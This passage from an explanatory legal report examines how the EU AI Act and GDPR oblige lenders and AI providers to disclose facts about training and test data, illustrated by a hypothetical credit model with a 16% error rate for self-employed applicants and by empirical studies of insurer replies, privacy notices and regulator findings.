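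Applicants get less information than the lender does. Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, the lender must tell them that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make a decision about them. Under Article 86, a person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

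| Provision | Information about the data | Who receives it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | None by itself, but it makes the provider examine the data | Nobody directly | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Origin, selection, labelling, cleaning, tests and accuracy for groups | Authorities, and notified bodies where one is involved | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13(3) | Accuracy and, when appropriate, results for groups and facts about the data sets | The deployer | From 2 December 2027 |
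| Article 26(11) | Only that the deployer uses a high-risk system | The person decided about | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person decided about, on request | Formally since 2 August 2026, but with doubtful effect so far |
| Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | Type and origin of the data behind a general-purpose model, and how the provider curated them | Companies that build systems with the model | Since 2 August 2025 for new models, from 2 August 2027 for older ones |
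| Article 53(1)(d) | A summary of the training content of a general-purpose model | The public | Since 2 August 2025 for new models, from 2 August 2027 for older ones |

### Which of these duties apply in December 2026?

The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, unlike the part on the GDPR, is already law. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The AI Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 10, 11, 13, 25 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

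One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management, so the software company and the lender still have no harmonised standard for describing data sets.

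Many models will remain exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the AI Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39, the relevant date is when the first unit was sold. If a software company first sells its model in 2027, a lender could buy the same model in 2029 and still have no right to the instructions required by Article 13 of the Act. High-risk systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining a model on newer loans every spring would be a significant design change. Adding new kinds of input data is more likely to be one.

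The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so a refused applicant could argue that the right to an explanation already applies to the licensed model. The lender could reply that Article 111(2) exempts operators of older systems from "this Regulation", not just from Chapter III. The applicant might answer that the exemption is meant to spare companies the cost of redesigning and certifying old products, which has little to do with explaining a refusal. The wording favours the lender, so until a court decides, an applicant should base a request on the GDPR and mention Article 86 only as an additional ground.

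### What does the public summary of training data contain?

Suppose the software company uses a large language model to read applicants' business accounts. The AI Act calls this a general-purpose AI model because it can do many different tasks. The model's provider must give companies that build on it the information in Annex XII, including facts about the data used for training, testing and validation. The software company receives this information because it builds on the model, but a lender that only uses the finished system does not. Providers of open-source models are generally exempt from this duty, but they must still publish a summary of the training content.

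Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. The Commission published the template in July 2025. It covers these points:

- the types of content, their approximate amount and the latest date of collection
- the names of large public data sets
- whether the provider licensed data from rights holders, and a description of other private data sets
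- which crawlers (programs that copy web pages) it used, when, and the top 10% of internet domains by amount of scraped content
- whether it trained on users' data or on synthetic data
- how it respected objections by copyright holders and removed illegal content

Small and medium-sized providers only need to list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The amounts are rough. For text, one category runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a 10,000-fold range.

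The list of domains is more useful to someone who posted on a large health forum than the category "health forums" in a privacy notice. Someone who posted on a small forum may not find that forum on the list, even if the provider copied every page. The summary does not replace the GDPR notice, because the template does not ask for the legal basis, the storage period or how to object to the use of personal data.

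A refused loan applicant learns almost nothing from the summary. The template does not cover error rates or the composition of test data, and the summary would describe the language model, not the loans on which the software company trained its credit model. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. There is also a channel for companies that build on such models to complain about the models' providers.

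### Where can the 16% error rate get lost?

Suppose the software company launches a new model in January 2028, when the high-risk rules apply, and its test again finds 48 errors in 300 loans to self-employed people, or 16%.

The company will know this only if its test data include each borrower's type of work and somebody calculated the results for each type. A company that compares only age groups and sexes might report 8% overall and notice nothing. Article 10 requires the company to look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Self-employment is not one of the usual grounds of discrimination, so the company could finish this check without looking at self-employed borrowers.

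If the model's maker has the error rate for self-employed people, that figure belongs in its technical documentation, because Annex IV of the AI Act requires accuracy for specific groups. Article 13 of the Act requires this only "when appropriate", so a reluctant maker could give the lender only the 8% and argue that type of work does not define a group that matters here. This argument is weak because Article 13 also requires the maker to state any known circumstance that may affect accuracy, and the maker knows that errors are twice as common for self-employed people.

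The lender can also receive the figure but leave it out of its privacy notice. The instructions may go to the risk department while the legal department writes the notice from an old template. Or the lender may decide that 16% does not describe its own customers because the test loans came from banks in another country. The lender then has good reason to repeat the test on its own loans, but not to withhold the figure.

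Whether the lender must tell the applicant the error rate depends on the GDPR. Article 26(11) of the AI Act does not require it, and an error rate is hardly one of the "main elements" of a decision under Article 86. The applicant will therefore get the figure if the wide reading of "the logic involved" is correct or if the lender chooses to give it. The software company may also claim that the figure is its trade secret.

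In December 2026 the AI Act does not yet even require the software company to give the lender the figure. Unless the company volunteers it, the lender needs a contract to get it.

### Does the AI Act fill the GDPR's gap?

A controller cannot pass on facts that it does not have, and Article 13 of the AI Act will make providers supply some of them. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* similarly argues that controllers need the kind of information covered by Annex XII to assess risks and to give people meaningful information. Article 26(9) of the AI Act also expects deployers to use the provider's instructions in their data protection impact assessments. Once a lender has received the 16% figure in writing, it can no longer say that it did not know, so a notice that praises the model's accuracy becomes hard to defend as fair.

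The AI Act also covers more decisions than the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. If a loan officer considers the model's score along with the applicant's accounts, those rules probably do not apply. Article 26(11) of the AI Act still would, because it includes systems that only assist with decisions. Article 86 might apply too, since it covers decisions "on the basis of" a system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) read this as any use that can substantially influence the result, in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry. They add that a deployer cannot avoid the duty to explain by claiming that it used a high-risk system only for a minor task.

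Most of the information required by the AI Act goes to authorities and deployers. Wendehorst and Dorffner call Article 86, the right to an explanation, the Act's only individual right in the strict sense. The European Parliament added it late, and the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment has since made it much less necessary by widening the GDPR's concept of an automated decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right. EU law often does so for consumer loans, because Article 18 of the 2023 consumer credit directive lets borrowers ask for an explanation of an automated credit assessment.

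Article 86 also gives people less than the GDPR does. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* says the deployer has to explain the AI's role and the decision itself but not the logic behind it. Article 86 is not among the AI Act duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so penalties for private companies generally depend on national law. A person can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems, but Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt how far this counts as a remedy. The high-risk rules also do not require any notice to the past borrowers in the training data.

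The critics are right about who receives the documents, but this matters less if the GDPR's duty covers facts about the test data. The lender would then receive those facts under the AI Act and have to pass on the relevant ones under the GDPR. On the narrow reading of the GDPR, the lender could receive the 16% figure and not disclose it. The AI Act does not settle which reading is correct, because its Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two special rules on using personal data to correct bias and to test AI under supervision.

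Someone who only suspects that a lender used AI cannot easily ask for an explanation of the system. Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that if there are objective signs that a company used AI, including how common AI is in the sector, the company should have to give some account of how it reached its decision. They would keep this requirement modest, because it is hard for a company to prove that it did not use AI.

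## What are people told in practice, and does it help them?

The lender in the specimen notices is unusually candid about the gaps in its data and the errors of its model. Researchers have sent requests to real organisations, analysed their privacy notices and questioned regulators, and have mostly found much less detailed disclosures. They studied what people learn about their own data and did not count how often organisations mention training or test data, although some of the replies they collected refer to them.

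### What 26 insurers told their customers

Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, recruited 26 volunteers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, each a customer of a different home insurer. Every volunteer sent the same request in their own language, citing Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR and asking for an explanation, in formulas or in words, of how the insurer set the premium. The insurers did not know that researchers were involved. They covered at least 90% of the market in Sweden but less than half in the Netherlands and in Poland.

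Two of the 26 insurers never replied, and three replied without naming a single pricing factor. The other 21 named at least one, most often the address. Only four insurers, two Danish and two Swedish, explained how any factor affected the price. One of the Danish companies wrote that it charged less in neighbourhoods where the risk of burglary was small. The Danish replies ran from 45 to 661 words, and two came with privacy policies of 10 and 20 pages. Dexe and colleagues found that no reply covered everything an insurer could reasonably be expected to use.

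Several insurers denied making automated decisions. A Finnish company argued that a price is an offer, not a decision. Another said that an employee took part in the calculation and made the final decision, and a Polish insurer described its software as having an "auxiliary, not a decisive, function". Dexe and colleagues could not check these statements, and some may be true. But the volunteers sent their requests between December 2018 and May 2021, before the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment, which weakened the last two arguments for cases where the employee nearly always accepts what the software proposes. A Danish insurer that also denied making automated decisions still gave one of the fullest explanations.

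Many companies cited business secrecy, and one based its claim on Article 22(1) GDPR, which does not mention secrets. Companies that cited secrecy were not always less open than the rest. A Swedish insurer refused to reveal its formulas but listed the factors it used, which were the customer's address, age, household size, claims and years with the company. It was largely right to withhold the formulas, but where Article 22 applies it would now also have to explain this customer's result.

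The researchers sorted the replies by topic. Training and test data were not among the topics, and the closest was "information on other customers". The same Swedish insurer wrote that it also looked at how many claims came from a residential area, and a Danish one mentioned "data and associated statistical models". Customers can tell from such replies that other people's claims affect what they pay, but not whose claims these were, which years they cover or how often the model is wrong.

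Dexe and colleagues also compared the replies with four styles of explanation that Binns and colleagues tested in a 2018 experiment. An organisation can list the factors and their influence, show how different details would have changed the result, describe a similar past case, or give figures for people in the same group. Nearly all the insurers listed factors, usually without explaining their influence, and none clearly used any of the other three styles. Describing a past case or giving group figures would have meant revealing something about other people's data.

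The study is a limited guide to what people are told when they are refused a loan. Each insurer answered only one customer, and might have told another something different. It is doubtful whether the price of home insurance affects people significantly enough to fall under Article 22, and some companies may have told customers more than the law required. The study is best read as evidence of what companies volunteer when their duty is unclear.

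Other requests have produced similar results. Dexe and colleagues cite Sørum and Presthus, who approached 15 consumer companies and reported in 2020 that none had explained its algorithms or automated decisions. The review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reports that three of the seven Swedish insurers gave no information about the basic workings of the insurance. Those seven replies are also part of the larger study, so they are not additional evidence. In another study in the review, 56% of cases needed a reminder before anything but an automatic message arrived.

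### What data protection authorities see

Custers and Heijne surveyed the data protection authorities of 30 countries. They received 21 completed surveys between December 2020 and July 2021, and also interviewed seven experts from privacy organisations. They asked the authorities what controllers actually provide when someone makes an access request about an automated decision, and what controllers must provide for the information to be "meaningful". Many authorities skipped the first question, and 16 answered the second.

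| Type of information | Authorities that said controllers provide it | Authorities that called it essential |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected from the person | 12 of 12 | 14 of 16 |
| Data obtained elsewhere | 7 of 11 | 13 of 16 |
| Data the controller inferred | 8 of 12 | 13 of 16 |
| Categories or profiles in which it placed the person | 7 of 12 | 14 of 16 |
| How the algorithm works, or its rationale | 3 of 10 | 11 of 16 |
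| The program code | 0 of 10 | 1 of 16 |

Custers and Heijne conclude that controllers rarely or never provide most of the types of information they asked about. Their figures support this for the workings of the algorithm and for its consequences, where only one authority in eight said that controllers list pros and cons. But most of the authorities that answered said that people do get the data themselves. Some authorities may have misunderstood the question, because two of the 16 did not call data collected from the person essential, although the right of access clearly covers such data.

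The list that the authorities received did not include training or test data. An authority that ticked "how the algorithm works" could have meant a description of past loans, or just a sentence about income and debts.

The authorities also based their impressions largely on complaints, and hardly anybody complains about the logic of a decision. Only the Maltese and Spanish authorities mentioned such complaints, one each, and the Maltese case predated the GDPR. In the Spanish case, CaixaBank Payments refused a man a credit card. He asked for his data and found the answer incomplete. The Spanish authority, the AEPD, agreed that the company had not told him about the logic, or even that an automated system had made the decision, and ordered it to answer fully. Most people in his position would have had little reason to suspect that the decision was automated, so the lack of complaints is poor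 evidence that applicants are satisfied.

### What privacy notices contain

Privacy policies show what companies tell everyone, not just a customer who makes an access request. For *Automated Detection of GDPR Disclosure Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Al Rahat, Le and Tian (2021) collected the policies of 9,761 of the most visited websites in the UK in October 2018, five months after the GDPR took effect. In 1,080 of these policies, their annotators marked passages that met one of 18 requirements, such as naming the storage period or the right to complain. The researchers then trained a model on these examples and used it to classify all 9,761 policies.

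By this count, 15.3% of the policies gave information on profiling or automated decisions, and 3% met all 18 requirements. Both figures probably understate how well companies complied. Al Rahat and colleagues expected every policy to address every requirement, even where it did not apply. A website that makes no automated decisions, for example, has no duty under Articles 13 and 14 to say so. The 3% also depends on the classifier, which was right about 89% of the time. If it missed each requirement in one out of ten policies that met it, independently of the others, it would recognise only 0.9^18, or 15%, of the policies that met all 18.

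None of the study's 18 labels covers training data, so the study would not have recorded even a detailed description of a company's training, validation and test data. The figures are also from 2018, when few of the companies can have had a large language model to write about.

### What the Irish regulator found, and what the joint checks may add

More recent evidence comes from Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers the regulator's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, when it dealt with about 180 AI products and services from companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Most of these contacts ended in recommendations to the company, according to the regulator's announcement of the report (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

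Transparency was one of the most frequent problems. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, says it featured in 72% of the supervisors' "decisions", but the charts in the underlying report count the issues cited in recommendations, so the 72% is probably a share of those. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they considered legitimate, such as the risk that criminals might evade a fraud detection system if they knew about it. Supervisors also warned companies against notices that are hard to find, that do not address the users, or that belong to a feature the person never opens. They added that being transparent after the processing, however fully, does not make up for failing to inform people beforehand.

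The 72% shows that companies with large legal departments often needed correction on this point, but it is not the share of AI products with defective notices. Supervision of this kind is voluntary and often takes place before a launch, so some of the problems were in drafts that no user ever saw. The figure also covers very different technologies, from language models to age checks and facial recognition, so we can't tell from it how many of the recommendations concerned training data. The companies are also not typical lenders or employers.

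The Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) that it had been in contact in recent weeks with several global technology companies about AI agents, other personalised tools and the related training of models.

A coordinated check by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) may give a broader picture of how organisations meet their duties under Articles 12 to 14. It began on 19 March 2026, and 25 authorities are taking part, according to the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026). They contact organisations in different sectors, either to gather facts or as part of formal enforcement, and the Board then combines their findings in a joint report, which does not appear to be out yet. The authority in Brandenburg chose to focus on recruitment agencies, where an automated ranking can decide whether an employer sees an application. Its results could be especially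 useful if it asks the agencies about training data as well as the applicants' own data.

### Does it help to know about the data?

In *Data-centric explanations* (2021), Ariful Islam Anik and Andrea Bunt described the training data behind several machine learning systems to ordinary users, and examined how much they trusted the systems and how fair they found them. The results suggest that such descriptions can change people's trust and help them judge fairness.

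This is encouraging, but trust is an imperfect measure of success. If the training data are poor, a good description should reduce trust. A description can also raise trust without justification, for instance because giving many details makes a company look conscientious. The participants were also judging scenarios. Someone who has just been refused a loan is under more pressure, has more reason to read closely, and knows things about their own finances that may contradict the model.

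By contrast, Dexe and colleagues report that participants in the experiment by Binns and colleagues considered explanations less just when these described a similar past case than when they listed the influence of each factor or showed how different details would change the result. Participants found the last kind especially useful because it suggested what to do next. Their preferences are a weak reason for a lender to leave past loans out of its explanations altogether, because applicants could feel fairly treated and well informed even if they were wrongly refused by a model that overstates the risk for their whole group.

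Lawyers have also judged explanations, in a study by State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), *The explanation dialogues*. The researchers invented a case in which a bank's computer decides on a credit application, and showed legal experts explanations from two kinds of software. One kind shows how much each detail contributed to the result. The other shows similar applicants who would have got a different result, much as the lender's reply to its refused applicant did. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed six legal professionals.

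The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. They did not agree that any of the methods complied with the GDPR, and their view of each method depended closely on whether it would help people exercise their rights. That emphasis on rights matches the CJEU's reasoning, but there were too few experts to say how common the view is among lawyers. Neither kind of software describes the training data, so the study does not test whether such a description would have satisfied the experts. The experts were also not contesting refusals of their own. Their responses still indicate to lenders that the raw output of explanation software is not enough, even for readers with legal training.

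Even an explanation that applicants understand may not help them, because the lender writes it and has an interest in defending its decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations work well where everyone has the same goal, such as developers looking for a fault in their own model. A lender that refuses a loan, by contrast, expects the applicant to use the explanation against it. Since software can generate many explanations of the same result, the lender can pick one that suits it, and the applicant cannot tell.

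The lender's own formula illustrates the point. Its reply named the repayments as the main reason for the refusal, ahead of the missed payment. Software that measures contributions typically multiplies the weight of each detail in such a formula by the difference between the applicant and some comparison. Suppose the average past borrower spent 15% of income on repayments and had missed 0.2 payments:

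| The lender compares the applicant with | Repayments add | The missed payment adds | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no repayments and no missed payments | 3 × 0.30 = 0.90 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 | Repayments |
| The average past borrower | 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | Missed payment |

Both answers are correct, but the first would lead the applicant to try to pay off debts, and the second to ring the phone company to check the bill. A lender wanting to avoid questions about the credit agency's data could always choose the first comparison without lying. To judge the explanation, the applicant needs to know which comparison the lender used, which in the second row is a fact about the past loans.

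Bordt and colleagues make an argument but do not test it with an experiment, so they do not show how often companies choose explanations in this way. They conclude that it is usually better to test a model's decisions directly than to rely on explanations of them. This is a reason to publish error rates from the test data, since 40 wrong refusals among 282 good borrowers are harder to present favourably than an explanation. But the lender still decides what counts as a default and which loans to test. An authority that repeats the test is also in a better position than an applicant who reads about it.

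Nobody in these studies looked at whether an account of training and test data leads to better outcomes for people who were really refused. A lender could find out. It would send every second refused applicant the short text about its past loans, and send the others only what the GDPR clearly requires. It would then count how often its staff reversed the refusal on review. If they reversed 1% of refusals without the text and 2% with it, the lender would need about

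(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would also have to follow the loans it granted on review. A higher number of reversals is an improvement only if these borrowers go on to repay. Otherwise the text has merely made some applicants better at arguing.

### If hardly anyone reads the notice

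Sceptics object that all this effort goes into notices that people ignore. Most people are interested in the loan rather than the notice, which they see before anything has gone wrong. More detail makes the problem worse. The 20-page policy that one Danish customer received takes about half an hour to read at normal speed, and very little of it can have concerned the premium. A reader may miss the one sentence that matters. A regulator that demands more information about training data may just get longer notices.

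The objection is strong against any plan that relies on each applicant reading and understanding the notice. It also explains why it matters where the information appears. People have a reason to read a refusal letter, so the most useful facts about the data belong there as well as in the notice. A few sentences on how the model performs for self-employed people would not overwhelm them.

People may also need less detail than critics of short explanations assume. Dexe and colleagues draw on Wilson and Keil, who argued in 1998 that most everyday explanations are shallow but still give people a sense of understanding. Customers know roughly why an address matters to an insurer, so a list of factors may tell them more than it seems to. But Dexe and colleagues say companies cannot use this as a legal defence. The argument is also weak for training data, because applicants have no everyday knowledge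 of how a model treats missing incomes.

The main reply to the objection is that a notice can help even if few people read it. Suppose 10,000 people apply to the lender in a year, and one in 2,000 opens the second page and recognises a problem in it. The lender can expect five such readers, and the chance of having none is under 1%. One of them may be a debt adviser, a journalist or someone at a consumer organisation, and a single complaint can lead the lender to change the notice or the model for everybody.

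There is evidence that advocacy groups and regulators read privacy notices and act on them. The group noyb complained about Meta's plans after reading a change to its privacy policy. Its *Annual Report 2025 out now!* (2026) lists 21 GDPR complaints filed in 2025, though some may not have concerned notices. The Italian authority's case against OpenAI was based partly on what the company's policy left out. Regulators also read notices without waiting for a complaint. *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, says the Irish regulator raised concerns about a chatbot on the shopping site Etsy. Etsy then added a link to its help centre and a reference to storage periods in its privacy policy.

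Notices are useful to authorities even though authorities can demand the technical documents themselves, because they first need a reason to pick one lender out of thousands. An error rate of 16% for self-employed people is such a reason, and the absence of error rates can be one too if competitors' notices include them.

This reply depends on the notice containing something specific. If a lender writes only that it "regularly tests" its model, an adviser can do no more with that than the applicant can. The reply also depends on which companies get scrutiny. noyb and the Irish regulator deal largely with technology companies that have millions of users, and a regional lender could go unnoticed for years. A local debt adviser is more likely to see the lender's notice but may not know what a test set is. The fuller page should therefore make sense to advisers without statistical training, even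 if few applicants open it.

People have recently begun to use software for some of this reading and writing. Mondaq's *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2025*, an article on a legal news site, reports that complaints to the Irish regulator rose by 45% in 2025 and that many of the people who complained had used AI tools for their letters. DataAgenda's *NewsBox Datenschutz* (2026), a German newsletter, reports that complaints in Lower Saxony rose by about 70% to 4,022. Its editorial attributes this partly to chatbots that supply a complaint template when they answer a question about data protection.

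The editorial welcomes the help for people who cannot write official letters or pay for advice, but warns of long submissions with invented file numbers, which staff still have to read while people with good cases wait. Rather than making it harder to complain, it recommends that companies and authorities write more clearly so that people send fewer such letters.

Chatbots weaken the lender's argument that detail overwhelms people. An applicant can paste the second page into one and ask what it means for a self-employed graphic designer with fourteen months in business. A good answer would pick out the line about young businesses and suggest asking staff to look at the accounts. The chatbot may misread the page, so the applicant should check the line before quoting it to the lender. If the lender left the line out, the chatbot can't supply it and may present a guess as fact.

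Anyone can read the notice on a lender's website and compare it with last year's, but a letter explaining a refusal goes only to the applicant. A consumer group that suspects a lender of treating self-employed people unfairly would have to ask many applicants for their letters to find a pattern, as campaigners asked people for their SCHUFA credit reports in 2018. It would not need to collect letters if the lender published error rates for each group of applicants in its notice.
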